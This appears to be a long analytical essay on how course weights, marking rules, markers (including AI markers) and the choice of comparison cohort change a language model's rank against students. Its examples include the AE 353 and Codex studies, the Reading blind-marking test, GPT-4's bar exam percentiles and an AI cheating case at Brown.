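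Even equal weighting requires a choice, because the result depends on how one counts the components. If homework, exams and projects in AE 353 had each counted for a third, ChatGPT would have been 4.3 points below the class average. If midterms and the final had been separate components, with each of the four worth a quarter, the gap would have been about 2 points. If each of the 115 pieces of work had counted the same, the 92 homework questions would have made up 80 percent of the mark. Weighting by the hours students spend would produce another ranking, probably with far more weight on projects. Choosing the weighting that best represents being good at control systems is a judgment on which competent people will disagree.

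### The instructor's own weights

One can reasonably reply that there is no need for neutral weights, because the instructor chose the weights before the model took the course, and they reflect the course's priorities. Other weights would give the result for a course that nobody taught.

The reply is right that choosing weights in advance stops a researcher from trying several schemes and publishing the one with the most striking result. Ornik is especially unlikely to have done this, because he was already using his weights in autumn 2022, in a term that began before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

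The students also knew the weights and could plan around them. If projects had counted for 60 percent, many of Ornik's students would have spent more time on them, and the class average would probably have been higher than 80.99. ChatGPT doesn't divide a semester's effort between exams and projects, so its marks would have stayed the same. Recalculating from old marks doesn't account for this, so the gap of 9.2 points in the last row of the table may well be too small.

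It is less clear how well instructors' weights reflect what a course values. Jonathan Graves of the University of British Columbia, writing in the *Journal of the Scholarship of Teaching and Learning*, finds little research on how to weight assessments in practice. He notes that one well-known book on grading has a chapter on calculating course grades but gives no systematic rationale for the weights. Some weights are meant to influence behaviour. A teacher may make homework 20 percent of the grade because students who skip it fail the exam, not because homework is a fifth of understanding the subject. That is a good reason when grading students, but it doesn't apply to a language model, which doesn't need an incentive to practise.

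Even a carefully chosen weight may not have the influence the instructor intended. In AE 353, a student with perfect homework gained at most 1.7 points on the average student, leaving aside bonus points, because the average homework score was already 91.44. A student with perfect projects gained up to 5.7 points on the average. Ornik calls his weights nominal and reserves the right to change the syllabus during the semester. In spring 2026 he allowed all materials and tools in the midterms, which he had planned to hold without computational tools. The midterms still counted for 30 percent of the grade, but they tested something rather different.

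The most serious difficulty for the reply is that Ornik and Bretl weight the same course differently. They teach it at the same university and wrote the same paper about ChatGPT, yet one gives projects 30 percent of the grade and the other gives them 60. With the reported averages, ChatGPT gets a B under Ornik's weights and a C under Bretl's. Each set of weights may express what the instructor values, but we can't tell from either how capable ChatGPT was at control systems.

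How much the choice of weights matters depends on the claim. If the question is whether a student could pass Ornik's course with ChatGPT, only his weights count, because they decide who passes. If the claim is that the model does tasks of this kind well, the component marks are more informative than any composite. If the claim is that the model is as capable as the student at the same rank, the rank must hold under the weights that other competent teachers would choose, as well as the official ones. In AE 353, even whether the model scores above or below the class average depends on which of those weights are used.

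### Projects since 2024

The AE 353 result is so sensitive to weights because ChatGPT scored 64 percent on projects, and that score is old. Puthumanaillam and colleagues pasted instructions into a chat window and had the model produce each project one section at a time. They found that its code basically worked but handled errors poorly and did not make the parts of a system work together well. They recommended more project work because it could still show real understanding.

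Developers have since built coding agents, which are language models that can open files, run programs, read error messages and try again. Running the code exposes many of the faults that made the 2024 projects fail. *Mind the Gap* (2026) measures how much working as an agent can help a model on a different kind of work, a standardised exam in office software. OpenAI's agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, scored 68.8 percent, 32.6 percentage points more than the same model scored in a single reply. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 53.0 percent, a gain of 16.4 points in the same comparison. Both were well below the reference score of 95.5 percent, mostly because of small errors such as wrong style names and chart layouts.

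Teachers describe a larger change. Christian Kästner teaches a course at Carnegie Mellon University on building software around machine learning models, usually to between 100 and 170 students. He reports in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (2026) that AI agents can now do all of his assignments. He has moved 20 percent of the points on each assignment to a 15-minute conversation with a teaching assistant. An MIT committee concluded in August 2026 that AI can produce credible solutions to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", according to Higher Ed Dive, a news site about universities. A participant in the July 2026 workshop said that it is no longer possible to write programming assignments that resist AI. The discussion leader answered that it is possible, but that such assignments resist AI for perhaps a semester.

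These are teachers' judgements, not marks, and work described as "credible" could still get a mediocre grade. Akbar and colleagues also describe a 700-student systems programming course in which the instructor graded written explanations and videos of open-ended projects instead of the code. When she later looked at the code, it was poor and clearly didn't meet the specification. It isn't clear how much of the code came from AI or from which tools, but the case is a reason not to assume that every project completed with AI is good.

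With its other marks in AE 353 unchanged, ChatGPT needed 73.5 percent on projects to match the class average overall, well below the students' project average of 80.99. If it had equalled that project average, it would have finished 2.2 points ahead of the class average overall under Ornik's weights, and between 0.8 and 3.7 points ahead across all rows of the table of weights. Better project marks alone would thus have made its position relative to the class average depend far less on the weights.

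The students' project average is unlikely to stay at 81, however, because students can use the same agents. *Is This Code Mine?* (2026) examines 18 pairs of students who built applications with agents. The agents wrote 69 percent of the specifications that were supposed to keep the students in control, and most students could not explain the code to a colleague or modify it without the agent. In a course like that, the project component compares an agent working alone with agents working for students, and the difference in marks depends partly on how much the students contributed.

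## How marking rules and markers change the rank

Before marks can be weighted, someone has to decide how to mark answers, for example whether a program that nearly works earns anything, and a person or a program has to apply those rules to every answer. Premise 3 is that other defensible rules, or another competent marker, would have given the model about the same rank. The Codex exams let us look at the effect of the rules alone, because test cases decided the marks, and test cases always give the same program the same mark.

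### The rules behind Codex's 17th place

The Codex study by James Finnie-Ansley and colleagues, published in January 2022, used 23 questions from two supervised tests that students had taken. According to *Computing Education in the Era of Generative AI*, the questions ranged from adding up simulated dice rolls to finding every label with the highest value in a table.

A program earned marks only if it passed every test case for its question. The marking rules deducted 5 percent of the question's marks for each wrong submission, up to 50 percent. Codex had at most ten attempts at a question. A correct program for a two-mark question would earn 2 marks at the first attempt, 1.8 at the third and 1.1 at the tenth.

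Under these rules Codex scored 15.7 out of 20 on the first test and 19.5 out of 25 on the second. It solved only 10 of the 23 questions on the first attempt. If the course had allowed only one attempt, and those ten questions were worth an average number of marks, Codex would have scored about 43 percent instead of 78.

If only first submissions had counted, the students' marks would have fallen too, because they could also resubmit their programs. Nobody can calculate the new rank without the students' first submissions, but Codex would probably have dropped. A careful student with only one attempt will trace through the program before handing it in, whereas Codex wrote its answer straight from the question and had no chance to check it.

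The group that repeated the exercise with GPT-4 in 2023 kept the conditions identical, so a change in the marking can't explain the rise from 17th place to 4th. GPT-4 lost only a tenth of a mark on the first test, the penalty for one wrong submission on a two-mark question.

Thirteen students scored between the two models, whose averages were 18.7 percentage points apart, so one place in this part of the class corresponded to about 1.3 points. An average question was worth about 4.3 points, so a rule that decides whether a single answer counts can move a model roughly three places.

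Several marking rules in the Codex study could change the model's rank. One allowed trivial formatting errors to be corrected by hand. Without correction, a missing comma would have counted as a wrong submission. Codex would then have lost 5 percent if its next attempt was right, or all the marks for the question if every attempt had the same fault. The corrections therefore gave Codex credit for work that a person did.

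Codex also lost marks because some questions banned certain Python features, such as the built-in command split(), which cuts text into pieces. Codex often used the banned features anyway and failed the automatic marking. A teacher bans split() to make students write the steps themselves, which is reasonable in a first programming course. A marker who checked only whether the program worked would have given Codex more marks.

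The all-or-nothing rule could matter even more. On the Rainfall problem, the researchers ran each of Codex's 350 programs on ten test cases, and the programs did badly when the list had no valid values to average. A program that fails only on an empty list might pass nine of the ten cases, which would earn it 90 percent under proportional marking and zero under the all-or-nothing rule.

Suppose a model makes a small mistake on every question of a ten-question programming exam, losing a tenth of the marks each time, while a student answers seven questions perfectly and leaves the other three blank. With proportional marks, the model beats the student by 90 to 70, but if only perfect answers earn marks, the student wins by 70 to 0. Teachers can defend either rule, since a program that nearly works shows real understanding but may be useless to its users.

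### Blind marking at Reading

Essays have no test cases, so their marks depend on who reads them. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) tested how human markers treat a model's work when they don't know a model wrote it. In summer 2023 the University of Reading set up accounts for 33 invented students. The researchers submitted 63 exam scripts by GPT-4 under these names to five modules, or course units, of the psychology degree, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students.

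In three of the modules, students answered four questions out of six in up to 200 words each. In the other two, they wrote a single 1,500-word essay. The researchers used one standard prompt for each type of exam and submitted every answer GPT-4 wrote, removing only the reference lists it sometimes added. The markers were academic staff and trained PhD students, and nothing in the marking system distinguished GPT-4's scripts from the students'.

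The markers flagged four of the 63 GPT-4 scripts for suspected misconduct or poor practice, so 94 percent went undetected. They mentioned AI in only two of the four cases. GPT-4's median mark was higher than the students' in all four first- and second-year modules, and in one of them it was higher by almost ten marks, a full degree class. In the final-year module, GPT-4's marks were towards the bottom of the class.

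Overall, 16 percent of the students' scripts scored higher than GPT-4's median mark in the same module. If there were no ties, GPT-4's percentile rank would be 84. But Reading marks each question on an 18-step scale, with no marks available between 75 and 85, so there were probably many ties and the percentile rank was probably somewhat lower.

Scarfe and colleagues also report an 83.4 percent chance that GPT-4 would outperform the students. For each module, they drew as many student scripts at random as there were GPT-4 scripts, compared the two medians, and repeated this 100,000 times. The median of 14 or 16 scripts is fairly stable, so GPT-4 needs only a moderate advantage to win almost every draw. The 83.4 percent is therefore not the chance that one GPT-4 script beats one student's script. GPT-4 won nearly 100 percent of the draws in four modules and 19 percent in the final-year module,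 and 83.4 is close to the average of the five.

The final-year result is based on three GPT-4 scripts. Three student scripts drawn at random would do that badly about one time in five. Scarfe and colleagues note that the result fits the view that models of the time struggled with abstract reasoning, but they are rightly wary of concluding much from it.

A marker who knows that a machine wrote an essay may look harder for faults in it, or may be more impressed than the essay deserves. Blinding prevented both at Reading unless the marker guessed. Some markers suspected answers that seemed too good to be true, and a few ran exam questions through ChatGPT to compare. A marker can also suspect an essay and mark it down a little without flagging it.

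Blinding doesn't fix flaws in the marking criteria. If a marker rewards citations without looking them up, an invented reference gets the same credit as a real one, whether or not the marker knows who wrote the essay. Blinding also doesn't show whether another marker would have given the same mark. At Reading, the team first compared marks on a few example scripts. One person then marked each script, and a moderator read a random sample along with the failed and flagged scripts. The students sat these exams at home and may have used AI themselves, which blinding can't detect.

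### AI markers

A researcher with hundreds of essays to mark may want a language model to do it. Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, tested this on 761 psychology essays from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham, which staff had already marked for the students' degrees. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked them again. The researchers tried 27 prompts for each model on a fifth of the essays, then used each model's best prompt for the rest.

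British universities group marks into five classes: a First from 70, an upper second from 60, a lower second from 50, a Third from 40, and a fail below that. The University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026) reports that AI marks fell in the same class as human marks 35 to 65 percent of the time. When the researchers combined the three models' marks, the class matched for 63 percent of essays from Cambridge, 53 percent from Nottingham and 35 percent from Manchester Metropolitan.

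Even 63 percent is less impressive when compared with giving every essay the same mark. At Cambridge, a marker who gave every essay in the main test 65 without reading it would have been right 53 percent of the time, because that share of the essays had human marks in the 60s. At Manchester Metropolitan, the same approach would have been right 36 percent of the time, slightly more often than the three models combined.

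The models were better than the lazy marker at putting essays in order, and a ranking depends on that order. The rank correlation between human marks and the best model's marks was 0.67 at Cambridge, 0.46 at Nottingham and 0.43 at Manchester Metropolitan.

All three models pulled marks towards the low 60s. On average they gave First-class essays about 12 marks too few and essays below 50 about 12 marks too many. Where human markers put two essays ten marks apart, the models typically put them about three apart. Telling the models to avoid bunching their marks did not help.

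The models were also more sensitive to style than the human markers. Corsi and colleagues reduced 33 measurable features of each text to six dimensions, such as vocabulary and length. Together with the university, these explained 38.5 percent of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1 percent of the variation in the human marks. Averaging three models exaggerates the contrast because it smooths out their individual quirks, but the figure was still at least 32 percent for each model alone. Both people and models gave higher marks to longer essays with richer vocabulary, but only the models gave higher marks to essays with more complex sentences.

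It isn't clear why the models agreed with human markers so much better at Cambridge. In May the University of Cambridge pointed to its narrower range of marks. Corsi and colleagues later attributed only about an eighth of the difference in average error between Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan to the mix of grades. Most of the difference arose because the models were less accurate at Manchester Metropolitan on essays of the same class. An AI marker that does well on one university's essays may therefore do badly on another's, even if the researcher allows for the spread of marks.

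### What AI markers could do to a model's rank

Students submitted all 761 essays, so applying these findings to essays by a language model is an inference. The effect would depend greatly on who marks the students.

Suppose first that human markers have marked the students and an AI marks only the model's essay. Take a class with the average (62.5) and standard deviation (11.2) that Corsi and colleagues report for Manchester Metropolitan, and assume a bell curve. An essay that human markers would give 75 is at about the 87th percentile, or 10th in a class of 71. The AI markers' combined marks for First-class essays there were 13.8 points too low on average. That error would reduce the essay's mark to about 61 and its rank to about 40th. A weak essay that human markers would give 45 gets about 12 points more from the AI, which raises it from the 6th percentile to about the 30th.

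If the same AI marks everyone, most of this problem goes away, because squeezing all marks towards the low 60s in the same proportion changes nobody's rank. But the preference for complex sentences remains, and it matters more when marks are close together. The study's figures imply that an essay two standard deviations above average in sentence complexity gains about 1.7 marks from AI markers and almost nothing from human ones. At Manchester Metropolitan, the AI marks were about half as spread out as the human marks, so 1.7 marks would lift an average essay to about the 61st percentile, or from 36th to 28th in a class of 71. If a language model writes more complex sentences than most students, an AI marker could give it an advantage of about that size.

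Using several AI markers would not remove these errors. All three models erred in the same direction on 63 percent of the essays, compared with the 19 percent expected if their errors were independent. Having the same model mark the essays again would not help either, because it gave nearly the same marks each time.

AI markers also differ in strictness, even on computer programs. In *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (Jukiewicz, 2025), 18 models marked the same 6,081 answers from an introductory programming course, giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. The strictest model, GPT-4.1 nano, gave an average mark of 0.290, and the most generous, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave 0.608. The teachers' average was 0.726.

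The strictest and most generous AI markers were 32 points apart on a 100-point scale, while Codex and GPT-4 were only 19 points apart on the Python tests. If teachers mark the students and an AI marks the model, the choice of AI marker could affect the model's rank more than the choice of which model to test.

Most of the 18 models agreed well with the group's majority verdict but much less well with the teachers. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, none scored above 0.470 against the teachers' marks. Jukiewicz points out that the teachers may have been tired or lenient, in which case the majority of models could be the better judge. The models could also all be making the same mistake, and their agreement isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

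Short factual answers seem to be easier for an AI to mark than essays. Henkel, Boxer and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 mark school pupils' answers to short science and history questions. It reached a kappa of 0.70, very close to the human level, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An AI marker is therefore a more reasonable choice for ranking a model on a quiz than on an essay.

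### A model that marked itself

In June 2023, Zhang, Florin and colleagues reported in *Exploring the MIT Mathematics and EECS Curriculum Using Large Language Models* that GPT-4 had achieved a perfect score on questions from MIT's courses in mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science. A perfect score would put GPT-4 at least level with the best student in any class. But GPT-4 had also marked the answers, and when it marked an answer as wrong, the researchers' program tried the question again with a different prompt.

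Three MIT students, Chowdhuri, Deshmukh and Koplow, soon challenged the result in *What follows is a critical analysis*. Some prompts contained worked examples that gave away the answer. According to Wccftech's *No, ChatGPT 4 Can't Get an MIT Degree*, the students also found that the program used the recorded correct answers to decide when to switch prompts, and that ten of the questions were impossible to solve as written. They reran part of the test with one plain attempt per question and had people mark 96 of the answers, of which about 58 percent were correct. Iddo Drori, the senior researcher, withdrew the paper nine days after posting it.

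Repeated attempts and a lenient marker are a bad combination. If each attempt at a question has a probability f of getting a wrong answer past the marker, the chance that at least one of m wrong answers gets through is

1 − (1 − f)^m

If a marker has a 20 percent chance of accepting any wrong answer, a model with ten attempts has an 89 percent chance of getting at least one wrong answer accepted, even on a question that has no answer. The method of Zhang and colleagues would therefore inflate the mark of any model, including the far stronger ones available now. Codex also had up to ten attempts, but its programs were checked against fixed test cases and it lost marks for each failure, as the students did.

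### When human markers disagree

Human markers disagree too, but universities still rank students, so it would be unfair to dismiss a model's rank over the same degree of disagreement. To judge how much the rank could change, we need to compare the usual disagreement between markers with the gap in marks between adjacent places.

Corsi and colleagues cite two older British studies. In one, the correlation between the first and second markers' marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across the compulsory units of a psychology degree. In the other, pairs of examiners marked university exam answers blind, and the correlation between their marks ranged from 0.47 to 0.72.

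The marks at Nottingham had a standard deviation of 6.8. If they follow a bell curve, two markers whose marks correlate at 0.93 typically differ by about 2.5 marks on the same script, and two whose marks correlate at 0.72 differ by about 5. In a class of 71, students around 17th place are on average a third of a mark apart, so two markers typically differ by about 8 to 16 times the gap between students next to each other in the ranking.

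Real marking scales make the jumps more visible. Reading's scale, for example, has no mark between 65 and 68, so the smallest disagreement about a single essay in that range is three marks. With Nottingham's spread of marks, that would be enough to overtake about ten students.

The effect on a rank follows from the correlation. Suppose one marker puts a model's essay z standard deviations above the class average, and a second marker then marks the whole class again, including the model. If the correlation between the two markers is r, the second marker will put the essay rz standard deviations above the average, give or take

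√(1 − r²)

For 17th of 71, z is about 0.76. About two times in three, the second marker would place the essay in these ranges:

| Correlation between markers | Place given by the second marker |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | 11th to 27th |
| 0.72 | 9th to 41st |
| 0.47 | 9th to 51st |

A single essay can't support a rank as precise as "17th" for a student or a model, so this uncertainty is not a bias against the model. Universities can accept moderate agreement between markers because a degree depends on many pieces of work and usually many markers, whose errors partly cancel, but a model's rank often depends on one exam.

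More markers help, but slowly. If two markers have a correlation of r, the correlation between the average marks of two panels of k markers each is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the correlation between two single markers' scores is 0.72, the correlation between the average scores of two panels of four markers is 0.91. Even then, the second panel would rank the essay between 11th and 29th only about two-thirds of the time.

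Correlation also doesn't measure how strict markers are. Two markers can put every essay in the same order even if one gives each essay five marks fewer. If the stricter one marks only the model's essay, the model's score will be five marks too low relative to the students'. The best protection is to mix the model's scripts in with the students', as Scarfe and colleagues did, so that strict and lenient markers affect both. Outside university courses, *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance* questions the score reported for GPT-4's essays on the American bar exam because of how they were graded.

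Disagreement between markers has little effect on conclusions based on many scripts. At Reading, GPT-4's marks averaged a little over five points higher than the students'. Even if the marks were as widely spread as Manchester Metropolitan's and the correlation between markers were 0.72, random marking errors would shift the average of 63 scripts by less than one point. The study is therefore good evidence that Reading's markers gave GPT-4 higher marks than the typical first- or second-year student. However, a second set of markers could have moved any one of the 33 invented students many places in the ranking.

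## Which students the model is compared with

A model's rank would depend on who else took the exam even if every marker agreed on its mark. Premise 4 is that the cohort is a known standard, meaning readers know roughly how able those students were.

The best-documented dispute over this premise concerns the American bar exam, which law graduates normally must pass to practise. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10 percent of test takers. Other models overtook GPT-4 long ago, but its result is still the clearest example of how the same score can fall at different percentiles depending on who else is counted.

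### One bar exam score, four percentiles

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use, is scored out of 400 points, half from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from eight written tasks. GPT-4 scored 298, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half. Most states that use the exam pass candidates who score at least 270.

The organisation that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, looked for the origin of OpenAI's figure and found no explanation in OpenAI's own report. The closest he found to one was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the simulated exam, which mentioned a percentile chart from a recent sitting. Illinois used to publish such charts for its own, similar exam. A score of 300 is at the 90th percentile on its February 2019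 chart but at the 70th on its July 2018 chart.

The February group is weaker because most of its members have already failed the exam. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating it and 284 were taking it for the first time. On the two charts, the median score was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

About 23 percent of July candidates are repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated GPT-4's place among first-time candidates only. Then he narrowed the group to those who passed, on the grounds that a comparison with lawyers should leave out people who can't become lawyers. These are the resulting percentiles:

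| Comparison group | Total | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Depending on the group they were compared with, its essays were well above average or worse than those of about five in six people.

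Nobody publishes the spread of first-time candidates' scores, so Martínez had to estimate the last two rows. He knew that first-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half. The examiners scale the essay marks to have about the same average and spread, so he took 287.6 as the average total. He assumed that scores follow a bell curve and found its standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate:

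σ = (x − μ)/z

Here x is the pass mark, μ is the average, and z is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of people below it equals the share who failed the exam. His results imply a standard deviation of about 35. GPT-4's 298 is then 0.3 standard deviations above the average, which is the 62nd percentile.

For the last row, he removed everyone below 270, or about 31 percent of first-time candidates. GPT-4 had outscored 62 percent of the original group, including all of those 31 percent, so its percentile among the rest is

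(62 − 31)/(100 − 31) = 0.45

The paper's abstract gives this figure as the 48th percentile. In Martínez's table, a score of 300 is at the 48th percentile, so the abstract's figure may be based on a rounded score.

The 15th percentile for GPT-4's essays is probably a little too low. Martínez calculated it by removing everyone with an essay score below 135, half the pass mark, but some of these people passed because of their multiple-choice scores. If essay and multiple-choice scores had a correlation of 0.7, GPT-4's essays would be at about the 20th percentile of those who passed.

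The choice of group matters most for scores in the middle. A score of 280 is at the 73rd percentile among February test-takers and the 15th among those who passed, a gap of 58 points. For a score of 340, the gap is about ten points, from above the 99th percentile to the 90th. A model that outscores nearly everybody will rank high in any of these groups, so the choice matters more for a model that ranks 17th of 71 than for one that ranks first.

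### The essay marks and the researchers' reply

Martínez accepted the multiple-choice score, which he reproduced, but doubted the essay score. Official markers train for the job, follow detailed guidelines, and first mark 30 practice essays until their marks agree. The researchers who tested GPT-4 were lawyers, but they reported no such training or marking guide. They compared its essays with "representative good answers" from Maryland, whose marks are unknown. They did send blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave marks at least as high.

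A modest error in the essay score would greatly change the percentile. If the essays deserved nine points fewer, they would drop from the 48th percentile to the 31st among July candidates and from the 42nd to the 24th among first-time candidates. An error is much less likely to change whether GPT-4 passed, because it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark.

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael James Bommarito, two of the researchers who ran the simulated exam, defended the 90th percentile figure against the criticism. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and had compared it with candidates from before the Covid-19 pandemic, when anecdotal evidence suggested law students learned more.

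Neither reason addresses the repeaters. Throwing out high essay scores may mean that GPT-4 deserved more than 298, but it doesn't make February candidates a fair sample of people who take the bar exam. The pandemic argument does concern the cohort, but it would justify the 90th percentile only if later July candidates were about as weak as those of February 2019, which would mean the July median had dropped by some 18 points. Martínez is right that July is the better comparison.

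The claim determines whether to go further and compare the model only with those who passed. That comparison suits the claim that GPT-4 writes better legal essays than a typical new lawyer, whereas "better than a typical exam candidate" requires a comparison with all candidates. Even the scores of those who passed may understate what they can do. As Martínez points out, candidates gain little from scoring far above the pass mark, so some probably stop studying once they expect to pass. Students taking a course pass/fail have the same reason to stop early.

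### Who takes a course

A university course also has a selected cohort, and usually nobody publishes percentile charts for the alternatives. The calculation for lawyers who passed shows what selection does. If a model outscores a proportion p of some broad group, and only people above the lowest proportion c of that group get into the course, the model outscores

(p − c)/(1 − c)

of those who do, as long as p is larger than c and selection follows the same ability as the exam.

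A model at the 90th percentile of all first-year students would be at the 50th percentile in a university that admitted only the top fifth. Prerequisites have a similar effect within one university. If a model is at the 80th percentile in an introductory course and only the better half of the class goes on to the next one, it will be at the 60th percentile there without getting any worse. The real drop would be smaller, because admissions officers also consider things other than the ability in question.

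The standard a class sets also depends on who chooses to take it. AE 353, the control systems course, is compulsory for aerospace engineers, so it includes students who would never have chosen the subject. An advanced elective tends to attract students who like the subject and are good at it, while an elective known for easy marks may attract weaker, less interested students. Two courses with the same title and syllabus can therefore set very different standards, and a reader can't tell from the rank which kind of class it was.

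Sometimes the cohort changes within one study. In the informatics course at Oregon Health & Science University, all 139 students took the quizzes but only 51 sat the final exam, so a model's quiz and exam percentiles compare it with different groups. If the 51 were the more committed students, part of the difference between the two percentiles comes from the change in students.

### A take-home exam at Brown

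The standard set by a class can also change within a few months. Roberto Serrano's advanced course in mathematical economics at Brown University had never had more than 30 students, and sometimes had only eight, "but very good ones", according to *Professor denounces mass AI fraud on an exam at Brown University* (Pascual, 2026). In spring 2026, 86 enrolled. Serrano had announced take-home exams for the first time, because many students were still anxious on campus after a shooting in December. In *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating* (Svrluga, 2026), he says he now wonders whether the take-home exams attracted the extra students.

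The March midterm was closed-book but unproctored. As Gioino (2026) reports in *'Humanity has chosen to become idiots'*, the average was 96, and 40 students scored 100. In earlier years the average had been between 65 and 80, on exams that Serrano considers easier. He concluded that most of the class had cheated with AI. When his graders put the questions to ChatGPT, it gave a convoluted argument for a statement with a short direct proof, and the same argument appeared in dozens of students' exams. Serrano also found signs of collaboration, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *After AI cheating concerns, economics professors see in-person exams as a path* (2026). Students who often studied together had handed in identical exams and lost points on the same questions.

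Serrano then held the final exam in person. Eighteen students dropped the course and nine missed the exam, according to The Decoder's *Grades dropped from 96 to 48 percent*. The other 59 averaged 48.6, and 19 of them failed. Serrano voided the midterm and asked students to come forward. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating* (2026) reports that 53 of the 86 admitted using AI tools. Serrano concluded that AI cheating explains the midterm marks, but the university, which was looking into the case in July, has not made that finding.

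One student scored 95 on both exams, which was below the median of 98 on the midterm but the highest mark in the class on the final. A language model with the same two scores would have risen from the lower half of the class to the top, and it would have ranked below average in a study that used only the midterm. Most other students' marks changed drastically, and only two of the 59 came within 10 percent of their midterm score on the final, according to Tom's Hardware's *Professor suspected AI-powered cheating on take-home midterms, makes finals in-person*.

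Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026) reports that no earlier final in the course had averaged below 65. AI use during the midterm can't explain why the average on this final was so low. The larger class may have included weaker students, or students may have learned less because they relied on AI during the term. The exam may also have been harder, or the return to an exam room may have upset some students. Whatever the causes, the 59 students who sat this exam are not the "very good ones" of earlier years. A high rank among them would be easy to earn by the standards of the course, even though the exam was supervised.

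### Dropouts and zeros

A model's rank on the Brown final also depends on which students the researcher counts. Suppose a model had taken the exam and outscored 30 of the 59 students who sat it. A researcher could exclude the three who scored zero, on the grounds that they had given up, or could instead enter zeros for the nine who stayed away, or even for all 27 who were missing.

| Students counted | Outscored by the model | Percentile rank |
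|---|---|---|
| Those who scored above zero | 27 of 56 | 48 |
| All who sat the exam | 30 of 59 | 51 |
| With zeros for the nine absent | 39 of 68 | 57 |
| With zeros for all 27 missing | 57 of 86 | 66 |

Counting the nine absent students as zeros would also lower the class average from 48.6 to about 42, and leaving out the three zeros would raise it to about 51.

When the claim is about capability, a missing exam should not count as a zero, because it doesn't show what the student could have done. A student who hands in no homework in the last month may be ill or busy, or may already have enough marks to pass. The course still has to give that student a mark, and the official zeros belong in the comparison if the question is how the model would have ranked in the official results. A study that uses a university's grade records without checking will include these zeros, which will inflate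 the rank of a model that hands in everything.

Leaving out students who drop the course creates a different bias, because they are usually weaker than those who stay. A model that outscored 70 of 100 students in week 3 would outscore only 50 of the remaining 80 if 20 of those below it dropped out, so its percentile rank would fall from 70 to 62.5. A researcher can sometimes correct for this by using the earlier marks of the students who left. That would have failed badly at Brown, where Svrluga reports that 22 of the 27 students who left or stayed away had scored 100 on the midterm. Those marks would make them look like the best students in the class.

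### AI and half a million grades

The Brown case was a single class with an unusual history. The Texas grade study, Chirikov's *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation* (2026), looked for the effect of AI across a whole university. Its data cover 319 courses that ran every autumn from 2018 to 2025, always with more than 20 students.

Chirikov could not see which students used AI. Instead, a language model read each course's syllabus from August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and listed the tasks that the course required. The share of these tasks that involved writing or coding served as the course's exposure to AI. If AI was raising grades, grades should have risen more after 2022 in courses with more exposure. The comparison uses the equation

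Y = α + λ + β(Post × Exposure) + ε

where Y is a grade outcome for one course in one year, such as the share of students with an A. The term α allows each course its own usual level, and λ allows each year its own level for all courses. Post is 1 from 2023 on and 0 before. So β is the extra change after ChatGPT's release in a course made up entirely of writing and coding, compared with a course that has none. The rest, ε, is what the equation doesn't explain.

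For the share of As, β was 13 percentage points. Grades in exposed and unexposed courses had moved together before 2022, which supports attributing the later gap to AI. Exposure to oral presentations, which AI is much less able to do for a student, had no effect on grades. The effect was 16 points larger in homework-heavy courses than in the others, where it was under 2 points and could easily have been chance. If AI had mainly helped students learn, grades should also have risen in courses that relied on supervised exams.

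The implied rise in the average course is about 3 points, not 13, because only 24 percent of its tasks involved writing or coding. The actual share of As rose from 44 percent in 2022 to 48 percent in 2025, which includes any changes unrelated to AI.

This affects the percentile rank of a model that gets an A. The university awards no A+, so the model ties with every other A student. Its percentile rank is 78 if 44 percent of students get As and 76 if 48 percent do. In a course made up entirely of writing and coding, where the share might have risen from 44 to 57 percent, the rank would be 71.5. Judged by letter grades, AI has so far moved the standard by a few percentile points in most courses at this university, far less than at Brown. But letter grades are coarse, and many students who now hand in work done by AI may have earned As before.

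Which students moved up also matters. Most of the new A students in the study probably came from just below an A, since the shares of A− and B+ grades fell by 4 and 3 points while the shares of C, D and F grades hardly changed. Chirikov described a larger jump in an interview for Axios' *The ChatGPT era prompts a boom in A-graded coursework*: "We have a C student who is now an A student." The data contain only totals for each course, however, and the same totals could arise if some C students moved to B+ while B+ students moved to A.

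### When classmates hand in the model's work

The effect on a model's percentile is easy to calculate in a simplified class. Suppose a fraction f of the students hand in work exactly as good as the model's, and the rest work unaided. The model outscores a proportion p of unaided students. It ties with the AI users, and ties count as half, so its measured percentile is

p′ = (1 − f)p + 0.5f

With p = 0.8 and f = 0.4, this gives 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.68, so a model at the 80th percentile of unaided students appears to be at the 68th. If f were 53/86, the share of students at Brown who admitted using AI, the same model would appear to be at about the 62nd. Even a model that outscored every unaided student could reach only 1 − f/2, which is the 80th percentile when f = 0.4.

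The formula pulls every percentile towards 50, so it would make a weak model look better. But few students would copy from a model that did worse than they would on their own. In practice, the formula applies mainly to strong models, which look weaker than they are.

It also assumes that AI users would otherwise have been spread over the class like everyone else. If q is the proportion of them who would have scored below the model without AI, the formula becomes

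p′ = p − fq + 0.5f

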